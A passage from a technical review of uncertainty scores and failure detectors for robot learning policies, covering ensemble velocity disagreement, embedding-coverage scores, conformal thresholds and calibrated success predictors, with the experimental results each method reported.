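Many combinations of noise and action could have produced the same mixture, so the network learns the average velocity over all of them. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, write this average as

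$$v(x,s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a \mid x_s = x] - x}{1-s}$$

The velocity therefore points from the current mixture $x$ to the average action that the policy predicts given $x$. If two policies have different velocities at the same $x$, they predict different average actions.

Römer and colleagues turn this into a measure of how much two policies differ overall. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two policies is zero if they give every action the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. For flow matching on straight paths, it equals

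$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\left\|v_1(x_s,s) - v_2(x_s,s)\right\|^2 ds$$

where the average is over mixtures that policy 1 produces. The proof adds up how the divergence grows between $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. Both policies start from the same noise, so the divergence is zero at $s = 0$. Its growth rate at each $s$ is the average product of the difference in velocity and the difference in the slope of the log probability. On straight paths that slope is $(s\,v - x)/(1-s)$, so the slopes differ by $s/(1-s)$ times the difference in velocity. Multiplying the two differences gives the squared term in the integral.

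Suppose each policy produces a single steering command, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0.3 for one policy and −0.2 for the other. The integral is $0.5^2/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 12.5$. If both standard deviations were 0.5, the integral would be only 0.5, because the two policies would often choose similar actions.

The score can stay low at a traffic island because two policies that each go left half the time and right half the time have the same velocity everywhere. Their divergence is therefore zero even when the final actions they generate differ.

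To compute the score for an observation, the method does the following:

1. Policy 1 starts from random noise and generates an action in ten steps.
2. At each step, both networks compute a velocity for policy 1's current mixture. The method squares the difference and multiplies it by $s/(1-s)$.
3. It averages the results over the steps and over several random starts.
4. It repeats the calculation along policy 2's path and averages the two results.

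The weight $s/(1-s)$ becomes infinite at $s = 1$, but the last of the ten steps starts at $s = 0.9$, where the weight is 9. In the steering example with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ten-step sum is 9.7 instead of the exact 12.5, and the last step contributes about 70% of the ten-step sum.

The score is still a kind of ensemble disagreement, so it is zero when both policies predict the same wrong action. Römer and colleagues also fine-tune both policies from the same pretrained model, on the same demonstrations in a different order, so the two have much in common.

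### Predicting success and choosing demonstrations

Römer and colleagues tested the score on ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The policies had trained on 30 other LIBERO tasks and three of the ten. The researchers then added randomly chosen demonstrations and retrained the policies over 15 rounds. In each round, they averaged the score over a task's starting scenes and compared the average with the policy's success rate on that task.

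The rank correlation between a low score and high success was 0.71 for SmolVLA, and 0.53 and 0.44 for two larger policies, X-VLA and FastWAM. The next best score, based on the variance between the two policies' finished actions, had correlations of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27, in the same order.

Their procedure for collecting data, SAVE, uses the score to decide what an expert should demonstrate next. It draws tasks at random, strongly favoring those with a high average score, and requests a demonstration from each drawn task's most uncertain starting scene. The policies then retrain on an equal mix of old and new demonstrations. With SmolVLA, SAVE needed 50% fewer demonstrations than random selection to reach the same success rate, and 22% fewer than selection by finished-action variance. Choosing tasks by uncertainty instead of at random raised the success rate by 11.1 percentage points, while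 choosing starting scenes that way added only 3.4.

Römer and colleagues tested SAVE on a physical arm with three tasks: placing a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer and closing the drawer. After 150 new demonstrations, average success, with partial credit for completed stages, was 47% with SAVE and 39% with random selection, the next-best method. Each evaluation had 30 attempts, so chance could explain the 8-point gap, although SAVE also scored highest at smaller numbers of demonstrations.

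The score was also used to detect failures during runs, with an alarm threshold set by conformal prediction from successful runs. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag. Across two simulated benchmarks and the physical arm, velocity-field disagreement reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the best competing method, logpZO, which measures how unlike the training data an observation is.

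On the physical arm alone, the lead was 3 points. Velocity-field disagreement caught 60% of failures there, but only 30% on the drawer task, and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. logpZO caught 90% of failures but raised false alarms in about half of successful runs. Velocity-field disagreement also tended to raise the alarm later. On a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, the two detectors were almost level overall (0.60 and 0.59), and logpZO was ahead on the physical arm.

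### Measuring coverage with one policy

Training and running a second large policy is expensive. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, instead measure how well the demonstrations cover an observation, using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which a network represents its inputs internally. They store the embeddings $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$ of observations from the demonstrations and calculate the variance that a Gaussian process would have at a new embedding $z$:

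$$u(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity between two embeddings, which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the length $\ell$. The matrix $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities among the stored embeddings and keeps near-duplicates from counting as separate evidence. The term $\lambda$ is a small constant.

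With a single stored embedding $z_1$, the formula reduces to

$$u(z) = 1 - \frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{1+\lambda}$$

If $\lambda = 0.01$, the score is 0.01 at the stored embedding, 0.64 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. It approaches 1 as the distance grows.

This formula doesn't include actions, so the score would still be 0.01 if the policy steered the wrong way in a scene from its training data. The method also assumes that the network embeds unfamiliar observations differently from familiar ones, which the policy's training doesn't guarantee.

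Keller and colleagues tested two versions of the score on SmolVLA. The *context score* uses embeddings from the part of the network that combines the images, the instruction and the robot's position. The *decoder score* uses embeddings from the part that generates actions, close to its output.

They repeated the SAVE experiment with each score. After 15 rounds, the policy succeeded in 65.7% of attempts with the context score, 61.8% with the decoder score, 61.9% with velocity-field disagreement and 54.7% with random selection. Three training runs per method are too few to rank the three scores, and Römer and colleagues had reported 67.1% for velocity-field disagreement in their own tests. The difference in GPU time is clearer. The context score needed about one minute per round, while velocity-field disagreement needed 44 minutes, mostly to retrain its second policy.

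The kernel-variance scores also never led to a repeated request, because the score at a demonstration's starting scene drops to nearly zero once the demonstration is in the stored set. Disagreement between two policies doesn't have to fall after they train on a demonstration, and when SAVE used disagreement as its score, about 6 of its 75 requests were for demonstrations it already had.

### Counting demonstrations does as well

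Keller and colleagues then compared the scores on the same policies, before any new demonstrations (round 0) and after ten rounds of random ones (round 10). As a baseline, they included a score based only on the number of demonstrations of each task in the training data.

They also measured *referral*, in which a stronger policy takes over the attempts with the highest scores. This policy had trained on demonstrations of all ten tasks and succeeded in about 80% of attempts. The weaker policy succeeded in 24% at round 0 and about half at round 10. If $A(q)$ is the overall success rate when the stronger policy takes over a fraction $q$ of the starting scenes, the share of the possible gain that a score recovers is

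$$\frac{\int_0^1 \left[A_{\text{score}}(q) - A_{\text{random}}(q)\right]dq}{\int_0^1 \left[A_{\text{best}}(q) - A_{\text{random}}(q)\right]dq}$$

Random referral gives 0, and the best order, which ranks scenes by how much better the stronger policy actually did, gives 1. Referral within tasks refers the same fraction of scenes from every task, so an uncertainty score gets no credit for distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

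| Score | Correlation with task success | Referral across all tasks | Referral within tasks, round 10 | AUROC for failure within tasks, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context score | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Decoder score | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Variance of finished actions | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |

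In the first two columns of figures, which average rounds 0 and 10, the count did at least as well as every uncertainty score. At round 0, the policy almost always failed on the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts on the other three. Any score that separates those two groups correlates strongly with success, and the count's correlation in that round was 0.94.

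Keller and colleagues also found that, for each of the nine scores they compared, the correlation with success closely matched the correlation with the number of demonstrations. The high correlations that both research groups report are therefore mostly evidence that the scores can identify well-covered tasks. This is useful on a new task or in a new kitchen, where nobody can look up the number of demonstrations. But the correlations don't show that a gate based on the scores could call the expert at the right time during a familiar task.

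### Why ranking attempts within a task is hard

Within a task, even the best score, the decoder score, was only slightly better than chance. At round 10, it recovered 0.11 of the possible gain from referral (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20). It was the only score in the comparison whose interval excluded zero.

One reason is that the same policy can succeed in one run and fail in another from the same starting scene. Keller and colleagues ran each policy three times from 50 starting scenes per task, with different random seeds, and divided the variation in outcomes by source. At round 10, differences between tasks accounted for 27% to 37% of the variation, and repeatable differences between starting scenes of the same task accounted for 20% to 25%. The remaining 44% came from differences between runs that began in the same scene. A score calculated from the opening images is the same for all three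 runs, so it can't predict which will fail.

An uncertainty score can therefore have an unimpressive AUROC even if it matches the true risk of failure in every scene. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time from half the starting scenes and 40% from the rest. A score that ranked all the riskier scenes above the safer ones would have an AUROC of only 0.60, because many failures would occur in the safer scenes and many successes in the riskier ones.

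Random variation doesn't fully explain the weak results, though. At round 10, about a third of the variation within tasks was repeatable. If the success rates in the example were 79% and 21% instead of 60% and 40%, the repeatable share would also be about a third, and a perfect score would have an AUROC of 0.79. Real tasks are less simple than the example, but the comparison suggests that a better score could reach an AUROC well above 0.61.

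A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Keller and colleagues ranked starting scenes by how much better the stronger policy had done in one run, then tested the ranking on the other two runs. The ranking recovered 0.27 of the possible gain, more than twice as much as the decoder score did. A score of 1 was unrealistic because the best order is based on the measured outcomes, which reflect luck as well as real differences.

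The scores also differed on which scenes were risky. Across all scenes, the rank correlation between the context score and velocity-field disagreement was 0.81 at round 0 and 0.59 at round 10. Within tasks, it was only about 0.26. The outcomes varied too much between runs to show which score was right more often.

### Altered cameras, instructions and robot states

LIBERO's standard starting scenes differ little within a task, so Keller and colleagues also tested the scores on altered starting observations. They trained new policies on demonstrations of all ten tasks and measured how well each score distinguished the altered observations from normal ones. The table gives the AUROCs.

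| Change | Context score | Decoder score | Velocity-field disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly reworded | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One typo in the instruction | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Fixed camera moved 4 cm and turned 6° | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise added to both images | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Arm joints offset by 0.1 radians | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
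| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average over 17 changes | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

All three scores detected most of the changes, but they largely missed the false position reading. A separate kernel-variance score calculated only from the robot's reported state detected it perfectly. An engineer can use such single-input scores to decide whether to check a camera, the wording or a position sensor, but these scores miss strange combinations of familiar inputs. When the robot received another task's instruction, which named objects that weren't on the table, every single-input score stayed at 0.50, while the decoder score reached 1.00.

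When a change came partway through a run, average AUROCs were similar, at 0.80 for the context score, 0.79 for the decoder score and 0.76 for velocity-field disagreement. These figures compare 50 steps after the change with the same steps in an unaltered run. They don't show whether an alarm would come early enough for an expert to prevent a failure.

Whether an uncertainty score detects a changed instruction depends on which internal features it uses. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave $\pi_{0.5}$ specific, ordinary and vague instructions for ten simulated tabletop tasks, with the images unchanged. They estimated uncertainty from plausible alternative weights for the network's last layer, and nearly every score stayed flat as the instructions became vaguer. One of these scores was a version of velocity-field disagreement that used the alternative weights instead of separately trained policies.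 When they added the embeddings of the images, instruction and robot state to the last layer's inputs, all but one of the scores rose as the instructions became vaguer. They suggest that the last layer may keep only the information it needs to predict a velocity.

Referral within tasks worked much better when the inputs were altered. Keller and colleagues used a stronger policy that had been trained on the same kinds of change. Referral based on the decoder score recovered 0.46 of the possible gain, and the other two scores recovered 0.40 each. AUROCs for failure rose to between 0.75 and 0.79. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of attempts and the weaker one in none. But when an obstacle partly hid the target, the stronger policy did 9 points worse than the weaker one, so referring to it would have been a mistake. Referral to an expert who is also unprepared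 for the change remains untested.

### Why an unfamiliar input need not cause failure

Keller and colleagues stress that their score measures how well the training data cover an input, not whether the policy can handle it. A policy may have learned to ignore a change of wording or lighting that makes its embeddings look unusual. Changes to the input that were easier to detect generally reduced success more (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79), but there were large exceptions. Of the changes that the decoder score detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail every time. Some changes to the scene reduced success by about 40 points, although the score detected them only moderately well.

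*VLA-Scope* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its detector recognised unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.945, but the robot failed in 77.5% of runs with a changed camera and only 27.5% of runs with a changed layout. A gate that called the expert for every changed layout would have raised a false alarm in most of those runs.

Distance to the training data can still predict failure on some tasks. In *DistAL* (2026), a distance score separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94 on one task. On another task, involving a pen lid, the AUROC for individual moments was 0.56. A gate has to decide at individual moments, so the high AUROC for whole runs is weak evidence of how well a gate would work.

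A policy can also fail in a familiar scene. When SmolVLA left Cowling's robot arm motionless at its starting position, a kernel-variance score would probably have been near its minimum, because every demonstration had begun with almost the same view.

### Entropy of the policy's own output

A cheaper approach uses the variety of actions that a single policy produces. *Action-chunk entropy*, one of the scores in both comparisons, samples many action sequences for the same observation and sorts the positions at each step into grid cells. If $P_t(b)$ is the share of samples in cell $b$ at step $t$, and each sequence has $H$ steps, the score is

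$$u = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_b P_t(b)\log_2 P_t(b)$$

If all the samples fall in one cell at every step, the entropy is 0. If half go left of a traffic island and half go right, in one cell each, the entropy is 1 bit. The score is therefore high at a fork that the policy has learned perfectly, and 0 if every sample steers into a barrier.

Action-chunk entropy can still correlate with a lack of training data, because a policy may produce more varied actions when it has no relevant demonstrations. This happened at round 0 of Keller and colleagues' experiment, where the score's correlation with success was 0.72. By round 10, every task had some demonstrations and the correlation had fallen to 0.15, while the correlation for velocity-field disagreement was still 0.66. Römer and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 for SmolVLA, 0.14 for X-VLA and −0.29 for FastWAM, so FastWAM's actions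 tended to vary more on the tasks where it did better.

Its performance as a failure detector varied widely. On simulated tasks with altered inputs, Römer and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 75%, close to the 79% for velocity-field disagreement. On the physical arm, it detected only 22% of failures.

Two other entropy scores measure how well the language model inside the policy predicts the tokens of its own input. These scores had correlations of −0.09 and −0.14 with task success in Keller and colleagues' tests, so they were no use for finding tasks the policy does badly. A sentence can be easy to predict even if the robot has never practised what it describes.

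Rao and colleagues get a similar signal without drawing extra samples, by measuring how much the path from noise to action bends. If the policy expects the same action $c$ throughout, its velocity is $(c-x)/(1-s)$ and the path is a straight line to $c$, but the path bends if the expected action changes along the way. Across 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, the rank correlation between bending and the spread of the policy's own samples ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. Paths bent both at forks, where the policy has several good options, and in unfamiliar scenes, where it lacks knowledge, so bending alone can't distinguish the two. Bending also doesn't reveal confident mistakes, because a policy that is certain of a wrong action follows a straight path to it.

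## Failure detectors with statistically calibrated thresholds

An uncertainty score can control a gate only after someone has chosen a threshold. *Conformal prediction* calculates the threshold from test runs of the learner, so that false alarms stay on average below a rate the engineer picks. Many recent *failure detectors* use this method. They compute a score while the robot works and raise an alarm when the score crosses the threshold. The alarm can stop the robot or call the expert.

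### Ranking the calibration runs

Suppose an engineer lets the learner drive and keeps 99 successful drives as *calibration runs*. Each run gets a single number, the highest uncertainty score it reached. The engineer wants false alarms on no more than 5% of future successful drives. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard rule, which sorts the $N$ numbers from smallest to largest and takes number

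$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. With $N = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because a new successful drive, if produced in the same way as the 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking of scores. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. This holds regardless of what the score measures or how its values are distributed.

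The 5% figure depends on the new drive resembling the calibration drives. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of all 100 drives wouldn't change the probability of any result. If the calibration drives were all on dry roads and the new one is in snow, the condition fails and the 5% figure no longer applies.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also only an average over the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected. With 99 runs, the threshold's real false-alarm rate is between about 2% and 10% for 19 out of 20 such sets. The 5% is an average over kinds of drive as well. If 5% of drives take place in snow, both in calibration and in use, a gate could raise an alarm on every snowy drive and no others and still meet the target.

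Limiting false alarms to 5% is harder to guarantee with a small calibration set. With 20 runs, the rule sets the threshold at the highest score. With fewer than 19, no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. With ten runs, for example, a new successful run has a one in eleven chance, or about 9%, of scoring higher than all of them.

An earlier use of conformal prediction in robotics was KnowNo, a 2023 system by Ren and colleagues in which a language model plans the robot's actions. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how KnowNo builds a set of plausible actions and asks a person for help when the set is ambiguous. If someone asks for the cup when there are two on the table, such a planner would keep both options in its set and ask which one the person wants. This helps with unclear instructions, but a robot that understands an instruction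 can still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping the cup.

### Why successful runs don't limit missed failures

Calibrating the threshold only on successful drives limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the detector catches failures. If the score were a random number unrelated to the driving, a threshold set at the 95th smallest of 99 scores from successful drives would still give false alarms on 5% of successful drives. It would also raise alarms on only 5% of failed drives, so the detector would miss 95% of failures while meeting the guarantee.

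In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on their detector's false alarms and openly acknowledge that it does not cover missed failures. Bounding those would require examples of failure, which they chose not to use because failures can damage the robot and nobody can list all the ways a task might go wrong. These are good reasons, but missed queries are the errors that accumulate and cause a crash over a long drive.

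### Detectors that need no failure data

Xu and colleagues call their method FAIL-Detect. Its threshold changes over the course of a run, because a score that is normal while the arm approaches an object may be alarming once the arm has grasped it. The method divides the successful calibration runs into two groups. From one group it computes the mean score $\mu(t)$ at each time $t$ and a typical width $w(t)$ around it. For each run $j$ in the other group, it finds the largest excess over the mean at any time:

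$$D_j = \max_t \frac{u_j(t) - \mu(t)}{w(t)}, \qquad \tau(t) = \mu(t) + h\,w(t)$$

The number $h$ is a high quantile of the $D_j$, as in the example of the 99 drives. The guarantee covers the whole run because each $D_j$ does. If we instead set a separate 5% threshold for each moment, and a run had 50 independent moments, 92% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. Their own score, logpZO, did best overall. It uses a flow-matching network that turns familiar observations into normally distributed noise. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's outputs, which tend to be far from zero for unfamiliar observations. *Random network distillation* also did well. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed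 random weights, and the match is close on familiar inputs but usually poor on others.

The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, because the engineer would have to pick a score before seeing the results. Some of the robot's thresholds were also quantiles of only 12 to 18 runs, too few for a 5% guarantee. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on the camera images.

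FIPER, the detector from Römer, Kobras and colleagues, raises an alarm only if two scores are high at once: random network distillation applied to the policy's internal representation of the scene, and action-chunk entropy. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. The two scores can't both be high more often than either one is high, so the bound on false alarms also applies to the combination.

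The drawback is more missed failures. If the policy confidently does the wrong thing in a strange scene, the entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm. It also raises no alarm if the arm never leaves its familiar starting position.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two physical tasks. They used three kinds of threshold and averaged the results over target false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%.

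| Threshold | Covered by the guarantee | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band over the whole run | Yes | 72% | 84% |
| One constant value | Yes | 59% | 87% |
| Separate value for each moment | No | 91% | 65% |

The paper's main results use the separate values, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the detector that catches 91% of failures. Even the band gave false alarms on 16% of successful runs, above every target rate. The test included altered objects and positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The same successful runs were also used to train the distillation network and to set the threshold, so the threshold is based on training errors and is probably too low. The physical tasks had only ten such runs.

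With the band, a detector that needed only one of the two scores to raise an alarm, instead of both, caught 98% of failures but also raised false alarms in 82% of successful runs. The paper suggests this version for robots that could injure people.

STAC adds up its score over the whole run, and Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that such totals identify failures largely because failed runs last longer. A detector that uses them can therefore show good accuracy in published studies even if its alarm comes too late to help.

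### Detectors trained on failures

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both failed and successful runs. At each step, a small network computes a failure score from the last-layer features that a VLA policy converts into an action. The only training labels are whether each run succeeded or failed. The idea came from a plot of these features in which failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. If failures have similar features across tasks, a detector trained on some tasks should work on others.

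The tests covered four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, with some tasks kept out of the detector's training. SAFE's two versions averaged AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on new runs of the training tasks, and 0.78 and 0.77 on unseen tasks. Comparing the features' distances to stored successes and stored failures worked as well on the training tasks (0.81) but less well on unseen ones (0.74). A version of logpZO that also used the failed runs fell from 0.80 to 0.71. The AUROC from the variance of ten sampled actions was 0.71 on both, perhaps because this method involves no learning specific to the training tasks.

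SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong and those after the robot had dropped the object. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the later steps teach a detector to recognise failures that have already happened. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is also a small network that uses a policy's internal features, but it trains on failed runs only up to the moment of failure. To find that moment, they had a video-understanding model label 3,180 recorded runs, at a cost of about one cent per failed run.

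They also changed the measure of success, counting a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure. The table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20%.

| Tasks kept out of training | VLA-TuG, training tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE, training tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
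| Individual tasks | 68% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Combinations of skill and object | 67% | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| Whole skills | 68% | 39% | 63% | 30% |
| Physical robot, one task | 48% | 26% | 45% | 25% |

VLA-TuG clearly outperforms SAFE when a whole skill is new. But both detectors get much worse on unseen tasks, and on the physical robot neither did much better than random alarms. SAFE's good AUROCs on unseen tasks therefore don't imply that it would warn an expert in time to step in.

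A detector can also act before the run begins. In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a detector on the outcomes of past runs. It uses the first images and the instruction to select whether the robot should start, reason further or refuse. This can keep the robot from attempting a hopeless task, but the detector can't respond to problems during the run, such as a cup slipping.

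### Small changes to one policy's weights

Lee and Har's method needs no detector training. It makes four slightly altered copies of a VLA policy and measures how much their actions differ from each other and from the original's. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ inputs, the altered version is

$$W' = W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A B^\top$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices of random numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. All the copies start from the same noise, so their differences come only from the weights. The original policy controls the robot. As with an ensemble, the versions should agree in familiar situations and differ more elsewhere.

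The copies are even more alike than separately trained policies, so they can also agree on a wrong action. Still, the score did well in 6,000 simulated runs under 12 kinds of change to the positions, backgrounds or objects. In a smaller physical test of 50 runs, the robot put a black cup in a box after training with a green one.

| Score | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, physical robot | Balanced accuracy, physical robot |
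|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | 0.87 | 76% | 0.86 | 83% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.84 | 71% | 0.72 | 73% |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.81 | 71% | 0.80 | 80% |
| Random network distillation | 0.74 | 63% | 0.95 | 91% |

Random network distillation ranked last of these four in simulation and first on the robot. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure may correlate more closely when there is only one task. In simulation, the AUROC for altered weights ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. It was lowest on a set of tasks with moved objects, where the policy succeeded only 21% of the time.

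The method depends on a good choice of $\sigma$. The best value was 0.6 for the policy in simulation and 0.1 for the version on the physical robot. At 0.3, the AUROC on the physical robot fell to 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har found the best value by comparing successful runs with failed ones, including ten failures on the physical robot, so an engineer with no recorded failures could not choose $\sigma$ this way.

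### Making stated confidence match success rates

A conformal threshold makes no use of a score's absolute size, so it can't turn the score into a probability of success. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train a predictor to state that probability throughout a run. They judge it by a version of the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome:

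$$B(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h_t) - y)^2\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is everything observed up to time $t$, and $y$ is 1 if the run ends in success and 0 if it fails. The prediction with the lowest expected score is the true probability of success given $h_t$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this probability the *value* of the situation and have studied for decades how to estimate it.

A common technique is *temporal difference learning*. Suppose a robot holding a cup above a box succeeds 90% of the time, but in one run it drops the cup. Training on final outcomes would label every earlier moment of that run a failure, including a good approach. Temporal difference learning instead moves the prediction at each moment towards the prediction one moment later, and only the last prediction towards the outcome. The approach then gets a target near 0.9, the success rate across all runs that reached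 the same situation.

The table gives Brier scores on unseen tasks for SAFE's recurrent network, trained on final outcomes or with temporal differences. Lower is better.

| Policy and setting | Final outcomes | Temporal differences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, physical WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 |
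| $\pi_0$-FAST, physical Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 |

Exactly half of the recorded runs on the Franka arm were failures, so a predictor that always output 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. On unseen tasks, the predictor trained on final outcomes scored worse than that, and the one trained with temporal differences scored only a little better. A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better ranking of failures against successes. For OpenVLA in LIBERO, the AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.65 as the Brier score improved.

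Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also got good results from a policy's action probabilities alone, without its internal features. For OpenVLA in LIBERO, a temporal difference predictor that used only these probabilities had a Brier score of 0.197, compared with 0.364 for their plain average. The raw probabilities predict the outcome poorly because some of the policy's uncertainty doesn't affect it. If the experts opened and closed an empty gripper at random as the arm moved, the policy will be unsure about the gripper even when the task is going well.

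Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changes the policy itself so that its probabilities become more informative. The method pairs a moment from a successful run with one from a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the run. If $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the policy's average confidence in its chosen actions at the two moments, the training loss is

$$\big[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\big]^2$$

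If the policy's confidence is 0.8 in a successful run and 0.7 in a failed one, the loss is 0.01. The loss reaches zero once confidence in the successful run is 0.2 higher. In 100 simulated test runs, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.45 before the change and 0.73 after it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the policy had been slightly more confident in the runs that failed.

The loss fixes only the order of the two confidences, so a confidence of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of success, and Godwin didn't test whether it does. The training also changes the robot's actions. Its success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs, though a difference this small could be chance. A simple linear predictor that didn't change the policy had an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to show that CalVLA is better.

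### Data that training error doesn't supply

Training error contains no record of what happened when the learner acted alone, and every method here needs one.

| Method | Runs needed in addition to the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect and FIPER | Successful runs by the learner |
| Altered weights | Successful runs for the threshold, and some failed runs to choose $\sigma$ |
| SAFE | Successful and failed runs, labelled by outcome |
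| VLA-TuG | Successful and failed runs, with the time of each failure |
| Temporal difference calibration and CalVLA | Successful and failed runs, labelled by outcome |

Failed runs are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect safely on a real road. Even collecting successful runs means letting the learner act under human supervision before the gate has a threshold.

### New tasks and changed conditions

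The calibration runs reflect only the conditions in which the engineer collected them. In simulation, FAIL-Detect's thresholds still worked well after Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run. On the physical robot, they changed the objects in two tasks, starting one with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula and using a green towel in the other. Thresholds calibrated on ordinary runs then flagged most runs as failures, and with some scores they flagged almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were justified, because many of the successful runs were slow and jerky.

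In tests, recalibrating the thresholds on successful runs from each changed setting generally helped. But a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such runs at first, and it needs the detector most while they are being collected.

Podolinsky and colleagues tried to guarantee early detection as well as a low rate of false alarms. They used Learn-then-Test, which checks many candidate thresholds against successful and failed calibration runs and keeps a threshold only if there is strong enough evidence that it meets both targets. Suppose the target is to catch 80% of failures, with 90% confidence. Catching 18 of 20 isn't enough, because a detector with a true rate of 80% would do at least that well 21% of the time. It would catch all 20 only 1% of the time, so that result is strong enough to pass. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, and the engineer learns that the guarantee can't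 be made for that detector.

Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 ways of dividing the tasks, for false-alarm targets between 15% and 50%. When it returned one, the false-alarm and early-detection targets both always held on the training tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of those divisions and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. Ordinary conformal thresholds met the false-alarm target on the training tasks in 57% to 71% of divisions, which is roughly consistent with a guarantee that holds only on average. On unseen tasks, they met it in at most 21%. The comparison favours Learn-then-Test because it leaves out the divisions in which that method returned no threshold.

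Guarantees on both rates also let an engineer estimate how far to trust an alarm. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, the detector catches at least a share $\beta$ of them, and false alarms occur on at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, at least 75% of alarms are correct if half of all runs fail. If only one run in twenty fails, the bound drops to 14%, and a supervisor may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

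### Thresholds that keep adapting

Online conformal methods update their calibration while the learner works. Suppose the learner predicts a steering angle and puts an interval of half-width $q$ around it. Each time the expert's action becomes known, a simple version of the method adjusts the width:

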